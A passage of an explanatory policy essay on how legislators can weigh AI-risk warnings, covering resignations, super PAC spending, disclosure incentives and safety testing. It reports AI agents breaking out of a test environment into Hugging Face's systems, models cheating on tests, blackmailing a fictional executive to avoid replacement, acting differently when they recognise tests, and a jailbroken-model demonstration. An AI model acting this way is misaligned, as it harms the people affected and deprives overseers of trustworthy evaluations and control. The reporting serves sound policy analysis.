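Many of the proposals were also older than the resignation. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that six House members had introduced a bill on independent security audits in July, and that Senator Thune was describing his own bill that month. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already had a bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch". Coxon seems to have done more to move AI up the agenda than to change what members wanted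 to do about it.

A senior Democrat on a House committee gave the most revealing response. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the member said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who come with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member questioned Coxon's judgement without calling him a liar or a publicity seeker, and a sacrifice can't answer that doubt because it is evidence only of sincerity.

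### Sacrifice, inside knowledge and publicity

Coxon knew the companies from the inside, and in the same week gave something up and got enormous press coverage. Any of these could have caused the reaction in Congress.

The timing suggests that the lost shares were not the main cause. Axios broke that story on the evening of 9 September, a day after Coxon's post, when the post already had more than 115 million views. On 13 September the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million. So about two-thirds of those views came before Axios reported the lost shares. Luna also called for her special session on the 9th. Readers did know from Coxon's first sentence that he had quit his job, which is also a sacrifice, but a common one.

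Earlier resignations support the same conclusion. Kokotajlo put a larger known sum at risk in 2024, but nothing similar followed in Congress. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, also criticised the company publicly when he left that year. By paddo's count, Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's. Leike was far more senior, so the difference probably has more to do with changes in AI over those two years than with either man.

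Coxon's inside knowledge was mostly about what his colleagues believed. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he worried about where the race would lead. His most concrete observation was that models now recognise when somebody is testing them. Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed his account of what AI developers believe, so a legislator could learn about those beliefs from people who had not given up their jobs.

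Members had other reasons to worry. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their AI testing bill that month. In the letter that Solender obtained, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had recently hacked public websites and systems, and that these incidents had removed any lingering doubt about what AI agents could do to computer networks. Coxon may have given them a good moment to press for a vote, but their argument would have been the same without him.

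Publicity probably explains more of the speed of the reaction than either the sacrifice or the inside knowledge. A survey of congressional staff could test this. Researchers would show everyone the same warning and randomly vary whether its author had resigned, had lost shares by resigning, and had ever worked at an AI company. They could then ask separately whether the author was sincere and whether he was right. If the theory of costly signals is correct, the lost shares should raise belief in his sincerity much more than belief in his warning.

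### The charge of a publicity stunt

In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, written for the conservative website Legal Insurrection, Stauffer (2026) pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. The dates do fit, since OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules earlier that week, and California enacted a law on how independent auditors evaluate AI the day after Coxon's post.

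But the timing is weak evidence of a plan. A governor can only sign a bill that the legislature has already passed, so Coxon's post came too late to help the California bill pass. And so many AI bills were under discussion in 2026 that a resignation in almost any week of late summer would have coincided with some push for regulation.

Stauffer also says Coxon worked at Anthropic for six weeks, while Axios reports four months. If six weeks is right, he was more than four months away from owning any shares, and leaving cost him less than it seemed.

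Coxon's lost shares are evidence against the charge if it means that he was secretly working for Anthropic's benefit, because the company would have had to compensate him without anyone finding out. The lost shares are irrelevant if the charge is only that Anthropic welcomed the publicity, since Coxon can be completely sincere and still useful to his old employer.

Dario Amodei made the second version easier to believe when he said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (as paddo reports), and then published a plan to keep building. His agreement confirmed that Coxon had described opinion inside the company fairly. It also made the supporting statements from Anthropic's staff less risky, because they were no longer contradicting their boss.

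### Election spending

The largest sums in AI politics come from donors to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the AI industry's super PACs aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Public First started months later to oppose Leading the Future and says it wants tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related non-profit on the condition that none of it went towards elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

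By Sledge's count, the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, adds that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. The total was about $59 million. Leading the Future was the richer side, with $34 million still in hand. Brockman and his wife had given it $25 million.

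More than a third of the $59 million ($21.3 million) went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature. He lost his primary in June.

Legislators can't infer from such sums which side is right about AI. Suppose a strict law would cost an AI company $100 million in profit if AI is safe, but only $80 million if AI is dangerous, because the law would then also save the company from an expensive disaster. A company that was sure of defeating the law would pay up to $80 million to do so in either case, so a donation of $25 million wouldn't show which it believes. Only a sum between $80 million and $100 million would show that the company thinks AI is safe.

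Donations to the other side have the same weakness. Someone who wants AI regulated for any reason, even to burden competitors, could give $1 million to Public First. A sum that would deter an ordinary person also may not deter a billionaire. Kokotajlo's $1.7 million is better evidence of sincerity than Brockman's $25 million, because it was most of what Kokotajlo had.

A legislator learns from super PAC money that an organised group cares about AI laws and will spend heavily against people who write them. This can change his vote without changing his opinion of AI. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores probably had that effect on some state legislators who were thinking of writing similar bills, although Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

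The threat looked weaker after the November election. In late October, Leading the Future's only significant spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it backed Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Graham, the AI super PACs' biggest bet of the general election, lost, as did most of the Republicans they had backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow".

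Cryptocurrency companies ran similar campaigns. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The two AI networks accounted for $59 million, about a quarter of the combined $250 million, so these figures reflect crypto money more than AI money. White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), notes that the super PACs went undefeated in races they were always going to win. When a group boasts about its win rate, a legislator should ask how many of those seats were safe.

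Spending by AI super PACs may hurt the candidates it is meant to help. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed that candidate. But a super PAC that campaigns for tougher AI rules paid for the poll, and voters often don't know who is behind an advertisement.

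An AI safety group could send a more informative signal by refusing donations from AI companies and their investors, because it would be giving up income that a group with commercial motives would want. Legislators would still have to consider whether the remaining donors want to hear alarming news.

### Why effort makes a letter informative

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, asks what a political leader can learn from the number of constituents who take political action that uses up their time, such as protesting or writing a letter. Each person knows a little about how a policy is working, but some are extremists who will act regardless of what they know. The leader should therefore subtract the extremists and look at how many moderates acted.

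Suppose a legislator wants to know whether AI-generated fraud is a serious problem in his district. He has between 100 and 300 constituents who write about AI at every opportunity. Another 1,000 constituents are moderates who will give up an hour to write only if fraud has affected them or someone they know. Of these, 300 write if the problem is serious and 50 if it is not.

| Time needed to write | Letters if fraud is serious | Letters if it is not |
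|---|---|---|
| An hour | 400–600 | 150–350 |
| A minute | 1,000–1,200 | 950–1,150 |

The legislator doesn't know exactly how many committed activists he has, but when a letter takes an hour, he can still tell whether fraud is serious. If an online tool cuts the time to a minute, as in the second row, 900 of the moderates might write when fraud is serious and 850 when it is not. He then gets far more mail but learns almost nothing from it.

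In the model, a moderate who expects many others to write may leave it to them, so legislators can receive few letters even when worry is widespread.

Kollman (1998) reaches a related conclusion in *Outside Lobbying*, a study of interest groups that mobilise the public. He argues that legislators usually have some idea which side of an issue is popular but are less sure how much voters care about it. Filling mailboxes costs a group far more if people don't already care, so a large campaign is a sign that the issue matters to voters. Kollman may overestimate how well legislators know which side is popular, given how badly congressional staff misjudged their constituents' opinions in the 2016 survey. If so, an office could learn even more from a campaign than he supposed.

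### Do letters and calls change votes?

For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Bergan (2009) had two groups that wanted smoke-free workplaces run an email campaign aimed at randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators. The emails had a substantial effect on how the legislators voted, more than the theory of costly signals would predict for something that takes so little effort. But each of the 400 members of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,300 people, compared with about 760,000 for a member of the US House, so a handful of emails there is a noticeable share of the electorate.

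The earlier finding that constituents' phone calls raise support for a bill comes from *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015), which studied a Michigan bill against bullying in schools. Legislators could please the callers without making enemies, because hardly anybody favours bullying. An AI bill that companies say will eliminate jobs would be a harder test of whether calls work.

Neither experiment can show whether legislators changed their minds about smoking or bullying. The legislators may have learned only that some voters were paying attention, which is all Kollman's theory requires.

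A letter is weaker evidence of its sender's effort now that inexpensive AI can write one. In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 advocacy emails on issues such as guns, health care and policing to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the others. Offices answered about 17% of the human emails and 15% of the machine-written ones (*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, 2023).

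A reply doesn't prove that anybody in the office was persuaded, or even read the email closely. But if staff had recognised the machine-written emails, they would probably have ignored far more of them. Today's models write much better than GPT-3, so the remaining gap has probably shrunk. Legislators can no longer assume that somebody spent an evening on a well-written personal letter.

### What 195,000 messages can signal

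ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs members of Congress, wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. It reports helping people send more than 195,000 messages asking US officials to support the ban. If each person wrote to one representative and two senators, about 65,000 people took part, or roughly 150 per House district (one resident in 5,000). The number is lower if some people wrote more than once.

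The messages are not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. Letters about fraud can inform a legislator because each writer knows something about fraud that the legislator doesn't, but few voters have private knowledge of whether a future AI system would escape human control. Even 195,000 handwritten letters would show only that people were worried.

Letters to legislators can show that some voters care, but the total is a poor measure of how much. If ControlAI had to reach 20 million people to find 65,000 who would spend a minute on a message, about 1 in 300 responded, and the issue matters to very few. If it reached only 500,000, about 1 in 8 responded, an impressive rate for such a campaign. ControlAI could make its total far more informative by publishing how many people it asked.

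An office can also check for itself. A staff member could spend an afternoon phoning 20 of the senders to ask whether they remember the message, what they think the bill would do, and whether it would affect their vote. If 15 remember the message and can explain why they sent it, the other messages from the district deserve some weight, but if only 2 can, the office can safely discount the rest.

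It makes sense for advocates to start with the easy message and then ask the same people for something harder. ControlAI runs local chapters, and 10 constituents who visit a district office on a weekday morning have put in time and effort that no online tool can put in for them. Staff can also question them and judge how well they understand what they are asking for.

ControlAI has sent another signal, which required more sacrifice than sending the messages did. It says it does not support policies that leave the extinction risk unaddressed, such as a moratorium on AI data centres. In a year when data centres angered voters across the country, joining the campaign for a moratorium would have been an easy way to gain members and allies.

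## Evidence a legislator can check

A resignation can show that an advocate believes her warning, but to show that the warning is true she needs evidence that the legislator, or someone he trusts, can verify. If nobody could have faked a test result, it hardly matters whether he trusts the advocate who presents it. He still has to consider that she may have left out other results or chosen not to run some tests.

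### Why hiding a result can give it away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) and another paper that year by the economist Sanford Grossman showed that, under certain conditions, an interested party that can hide evidence but can't fake it will reveal all of it.

Suppose an AI company has tested a model and knows how severe a risk it poses, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. The company wants the laxest law it can get. The legislator knows the company has a result, and he will match the law's strictness to the severity he expects. If he took silence to mean an average risk of 0.5, every company with a result below 0.5 would publish it. Only results above 0.5 would stay hidden, so he should take silence to mean 0.75. Companies with results below 0.75 would then publish too, and he should take silence to mean 0.875. This continues until he should take silence to mean the worst possible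 result.

If an advocate who wants a strict law has a test result and won't show it, a legislator should assume that the result was reassuring. Economists call this unravelling. The size of her bias limits what she can convey through claims he can't check, but it doesn't affect this inference.

This reasoning requires a suspicious legislator. But *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) showed that a less sophisticated listener can still reach the right decision if the parties informing him have opposing interests, because each will reveal what the other would rather hide. Both sides need to have the evidence, though. In disputes over AI, the companies hold most of it, and a safety group can't publish internal tests it hasn't seen.

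### When nobody knows whether a result exists

Unravelling fails if the company might have no information to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) used this possibility to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it would not harm the business.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that the company has tested its model. It then publishes any severity score below 0.67 and hides anything higher. A legislator who hears nothing can't tell whether the company has a bad result or no result. Half of the silent companies never ran the test, and their models have an average severity of 0.5. The other half are hiding scores that average 0.83. He should therefore estimate the severity of a silent company's model at 0.67, so a company with exactly that score doesn't mind whether it publishes.

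| Chance that the company has a result | It hides results above | Share of all companies hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100% | None | 0% |

The results companies hide are always the worst ones. More testing does not at first reduce how much they hide, and even when 99% of companies have a result, the results for the most dangerous models stay hidden.

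Before a hearing, a legislator can ask a company in writing for a list of the tests it ran, without demanding the results. If the company has to provide that list, everyone knows which results it is withholding and may suspect they are bad, so it has a reason to publish any that are better than people suspect. A company that falsely denies having run a test risks being exposed by any employee who worked on it.

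The company could also skip the test. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes standard legal advice that warns firms against putting known dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A duty to publish its findings gives a company another reason not to look for dangers, so the duty works best alongside a duty to test.

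Even full disclosure is little use to a legislator who can't judge what he reads. Suppose a rigorous test would produce an alarming report on 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it should raise his belief in a danger from 10% to 47%. But careless researchers make careful ones less credible, because anyone can write an alarming report based on a sloppy test. Suppose sloppy tests always produce alarming reports, and the legislator thinks, before seeing the result, that a test is equally likely to be sloppy or rigorous. If he can't tell which it was, an alarming report raises his belief only to 15%.

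### Choosing the test

An advocate can also mislead a legislator through her choice of test, even if she reports every result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report whatever an investigation finds but can decide how to investigate.

In an AI version of their example, 300 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the legislator will restrict a model if he thinks it at least 50% likely to be one of them. With no test, he restricts none. With a perfect test, he restricts 300. The advocate, who wants as many restrictions as possible, does better with this one:

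| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Safe models | 300 | 400 | 700 |

The advocate's test flags every dangerous model and three in seven safe ones. Half of the flagged models are dangerous, which is just enough to make the legislator act, so he restricts 60% of all models although he knows only 30% are dangerous. He also knows exactly how the test works and why the advocate chose it.

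Suppose a legislator minds restricting a safe model exactly as much as missing a dangerous one. If he follows this test, he makes the right decision about 700 models, the 300 dangerous ones and the 400 safe ones that the test cleared. If he ignored all tests and restricted nothing, he would also be right about 700, because 700 of the models are safe. Using the test leaves him no better off, since he correctly restricts 300 dangerous models but also wrongly restricts 300 safe ones, which makes 600 changed decisions in total.

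A more demanding legislator gets a better test. If he insisted on being 75% sure, the test could raise at most 100 false alarms and still convince him, and he would be right about 900 models. At 90%, it could raise at most 33. He therefore gains by announcing a high standard of proof before the advocate designs the test, provided he sticks to it afterwards.

Companies can use the same trick in the other direction. If 600 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the legislator would restrict every model unless a test cleared it. A company could offer a test that cleared all 400 safe models and just under 400 of the dangerous ones. A cleared model would then be slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, so he would leave nearly 800 models unrestricted. Testers could produce a test like this without falsifying anything if they stopped looking for dangers after a few attempts.

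A legislator who doesn't know the design is even worse off, because he may treat a flag as near proof when the flagged model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. He may also not know how many tests were run. Suppose a test flags every dangerous model and 10% of safe ones. If an advocate runs five variations and publishes only the most alarming result, she will have a flag to publish for about 41% of safe models (1 − 0.9⁵, if the errors are independent), which is almost as bad as the three-in-seven test.

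### What would make a test more trustworthy

If the advocate publishes a plan beforehand that lists all five variations and what would count as a failure, the legislator will see that four of them found nothing. Medical researchers register their trials for the same reason. But a published plan doesn't prevent a slanted design, since Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows the design from the start and is still swayed by the result.

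To avoid that problem, someone neutral should choose the test, and the legislator has to believe they are neutral. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official body whose report may be genuine or may be whatever a political leader wants. Suppose a testing institute has a perfect test, but there is a 20% chance that someone has pressured it to flag every model. In the example with 300 dangerous models, a flag means a 68% chance of danger, and the legislator still acts. If the chance of pressure is 50%, a flag means only a 46% chance of danger, and the legislator ignores the institute even though half of its reports are genuine.

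A tester can also publish its reassuring results. This shows the legislator that it reports good news when it finds any, which makes its bad news more informative. It also gives him something to compare a bad result with. If a model cheats in 20% of tests, that is much more alarming when the average across models is 1% than when it is 40%.

### What companies disclose

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that the companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. The companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training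 has just taught a model to do well on those tests.

A senator can help by asking for claims that could turn out to be false, such as "Our model disabled its monitoring in fewer than 5 of 10,000 runs," instead of assurances like "We take loss of control seriously." Someone with access could check the first claim by repeating the runs and counting.

Companies also decide how much to say when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Nobody outside the company could learn from the mistake, and the main evidence remained the conversations that users had posted.

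Companies find it harder to keep an incident quiet when it has a victim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to ask Sam Altman how the models had got around the safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). Both parties could agree on these questions because neither had to accept a forecast about AI to ask them.

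METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August. According to Cotra, it described its methods but not its prompts or code, and aimed to share enough for careful readers to form their own view. Readers still have to trust that METR is not lying, but they rely much less on its judgement.

The online catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to deceive. The catalogue can't show how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many millions of tasks went normally or how many incidents went unrecorded. But one well-documented case is enough to refute a legislator who thinks such things happen only in films.

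### What outside testers find

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find a real weakness. Both OpenAI models broke through. The main limitation, which AISI states in its summary, is that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. The results are still relevant to a legislator worried about stolen models or failing safeguards.

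AISI has also published a reason to doubt some alarming results. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has really exploited a flaw in the test. A high score can therefore overstate a model's skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, which is worrying in its own right.

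The International AI Safety Report reviews the whole field for governments, drawing on more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It includes reassuring findings too. TechInformed reported that the 2026 edition found AI could not yet carry out reliable cyberattacks from start to finish without people. AISI's December test makes that finding look out of date, at least for models without safeguards, so a legislator who quotes last winter's consensus on AI hacking may be wrong even if the report is the most careful source available.

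In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It compares 20 models from different developers on the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan sells security, so it benefits when people worry about AI. But it says it publishes every result, and a company that only wanted to cause alarm would not have published the 0.8% figure. That figure also shows that a developer can largely prevent cheating in these scenarios, which is more useful to a legislator than a frightening average would be.

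The tracker's weakness is that outsiders can't judge whether its scenarios are realistic or happen to suit one company's models, because Gray Swan keeps the test questions private. Gray Swan has a good reason for this, since developers could otherwise train their models on the questions. But it could let AISI or a university inspect them in confidence, and then a legislator would only have to trust the inspector.

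### Demonstrations for lawmakers

In April 2026, members of the House could test AI models for themselves at a closed briefing by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security. The researchers used American and foreign models whose safeguards had been removed. They also showed members that an ordinary model had refused a request to plan an attack, while one without safeguards had answered the same request with instructions. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report on the briefing.

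Members and NCITE students typed in their own violent scenarios, according to NCITE (2026). Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, said one model took less than three seconds to answer his question about how to commit a crime against a member of Congress.

The session was better evidence than a slide show because the comparison showed what the safeguards were doing, and because members chose some of the questions, so the presenters could not have picked only the ones that worked. However, it couldn't show whether the answers were any good, since a fluent wrong answer looks as frightening as a correct one to someone who knows nothing about planning an attack. It also didn't show how much the models added to what a search engine would have found.

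An advocate planning a similar demonstration could first have independent experts grade the models' answers mixed with material from an hour of ordinary web searching, without telling the experts which was which. The presenters in April hid the models' names, which is sensible in front of an audience but prevents anyone from repeating the exercise. They could give the names in confidence to a government tester.

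In May, Anthropic executives also showed members of the same committee how their Mythos model finds weaknesses in software (GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026)). Hacking ability is both a danger and a selling point, so a company has two reasons to choose an impressive example. Members could have learned more from the demonstration by bringing their own software. Garbarino had a more modest aim for such meetings. He told Axios that they helped ensure "Congress is asking the right questions" (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)).

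### Are the alarming tests contrived?

Some of the best-known warnings come from situations that researchers set up to tempt a model. Palisade Research, a non-profit, told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 88% of its runs by tampering with the game's environment, and that the older o1-preview tried to in 36%. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment*, models playing an office assistant discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Several models blackmailed him in most runs.

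Critics reply that a model in such a story has little else to do. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that both relied too much on striking anecdotes, too readily read human motives into behaviour, and used too few control conditions.

Anthropic's researchers conceded much of this, saying that they had deliberately limited the model's options, had put the compromising facts conveniently close together, and knew of no such case in real use. They defended the work as a search for failures before they cause harm. Crash tests are accepted for a similar reason, even though drivers rarely hit walls head-on. But a legislator can't use either kind of test to estimate how often the harm will occur in real use. An advocate who says "models blackmail people" when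 she means "models blackmailed a fictional executive in a test" gives a sceptic a good reason to doubt her next claim.

Ward's second reply is that behaviour from the staged chess games later occurred with real victims. The Hugging Face break-in is an example, since the agents were again trying to score well by a forbidden route. It is therefore hard to argue that only the odd set-up caused the chess result. However, the agents in the July break-in were also taking a test, and one incident is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

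Advocates can also answer the critics with the range of Gray Swan's results. On the same scenarios, one model cheats in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%, so the difference must come largely from the models. The scenarios don't force every model to cheat, which would have made the results useless for judging any of them.

An artificial test can also make a model look safer than it is. In the Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was probably a test. Coxon said that models recognise tests more often as they improve. If so, a contrived test may deserve more suspicion when it finds no problem than when it finds one.

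### Who can check for a legislator

Anyone checking a safety claim needs skill, access to the model and no stake in the answer, and few organisations have all three. The GAO and the Congressional Research Service answer to Congress but don't have their own access to unreleased models. AISI has the skill and some access, but it is part of the British government, and an American senator may not want to rely on it. Rival companies have the skill and a strong motive to find each other's mistakes, but they also share an interest in avoiding strict laws.

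*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, do part of this checking. But Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023. A legislator's office could rely less on any one checker by asking two with opposite leanings the same short question, such as whether a test shows what the advocate says it shows. If a company engineer and a safety researcher both say yes, the legislator can be fairly confident without understanding the test.

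The White House has turned to private auditors. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, and on 3 December they agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
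| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they are due to start a month before the standards exist. Each company will write its own standards. A company that also chooses its auditor can make the standards easy enough to pass an honest audit, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model chooses the investigation but must report its results truthfully.

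Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing loss-of-control risk, because it has no agreed measures yet, as a company's profit does. She would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge which investigators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

A legislator who hears in January that a company has "passed an external audit" should therefore ask to see the report. If he can't see it, he should at least ask what the auditor was not allowed to examine and whether the company can dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes. The House draft described earlier would settle some of these questions by law.

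### How much evidence should come before a law

In the 2024 paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence if they want laws that commit them heavily. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

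Casper and colleagues replied that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which make developers document and report what they are doing. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute.

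The earlier bill would prevent 100 units of harm if the danger was real, and do 20 units of harm either way. Suppose a reporting rule would do 1 unit of harm and reveal in time whether the danger is real. The legislator could then pass the bill only if it was needed, for a gain of 80 units. This makes the reporting rule worth passing if the danger is more than 1.25% likely, or more than 2.5% likely if the rule would catch only half of real dangers in time. A sceptic who puts the danger at 5% can therefore consistently vote against the bill and for the reporting rule.

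The calculation assumes that the legislature would act quickly on what it learned, and Congress might not. Casper and colleagues also call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which understates it. A small developer has to pay someone to do the paperwork, and companies fear that their reports will be used to justify later restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, but a company may reasonably worry that policymakers will misread the reports.

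The paper makes a stronger case about harms that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions and exploded on its tenth. Even if each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would have happened 39% of the time, so they were weak evidence of safety. A few years without an AI catastrophe are also weak evidence, especially as the models keep changing.

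Each side has accused the other of bad faith, or come close to it. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties which the 2024 article did not disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. A note later added to the article says that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues also place a 2024 letter against SB 1047 next to similar pleas for more evidence from tobacco's defenders in 1965 and a climate sceptic in 1990. The missing disclosures are a fair reason to discount the article somewhat, but the letter's resemblance to those pleas is a poor reason to discount the letter, because people ask for more evidence whether or not a danger is real.

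The two camps have since moved closer on policy. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. California passed SB 53 three months later, and Newsom signed it.

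## How officials respond to research, expert claims and stories

Checkable evidence helps an advocate only if legislators look at it and change their minds. Researchers have tested both steps on real officials, but one large experiment on AI measured only whether officials looked.

### An email about AI to every state legislator

In late 2021 a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, offering information about AI and a place at a webinar that December. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random.

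Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing rivalry between the US and China. Others got neutral facts with a fact sheet. A control group got a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Some emails stressed ethical and social questions, and the others economic and technological competition.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that facts raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control email, and treats the two as equally effective. The ethical and competitive frames also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

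Both percentages are relative to the control group, so they could describe a small change or a large one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3% of offices responded to the control email and that about 2,430 offices received each kind of content. The control email would then have drawn 73 responses, the facts 93 and the stories 98. Chance could easily produce the five-office gap between facts and stories, and 96% of offices would not have responded even to the stories. Anyone quoting the 34% should therefore also give the control group's actual response rate.

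Some of the increase may also come from the links themselves, since a fact sheet or a story is more inviting than an organisation's home page.

A click shows that someone was interested in a story, but not that they believed it. A legislator might open the story of a wrongful arrest because he thinks it is exaggerated, and in many offices an aide reads the email. Nobody asked the recipients what they thought of AI before or after they received it.

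The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) points out that AI policymaking still looked bipartisan then. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed a law on AI, and fewer legislators are in that position now. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so the email was least effective with the offices that had the fewest other sources.

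An advocate can reasonably conclude that telling a story won't lose her the attention of a technical audience, but a story that people click on may still be poor evidence. Suppose police forces use a facial recognition system a million times a year. If it causes a wrongful arrest once in 1,000 uses, there will be 1,000 victims, and if once in 100,000 uses, there will be 10. An advocate can find a victim to write about in either case, so a story about one of them is almost no evidence of how common the problem is (its likelihood ratio is about 1).

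### Brazilian officials and published research

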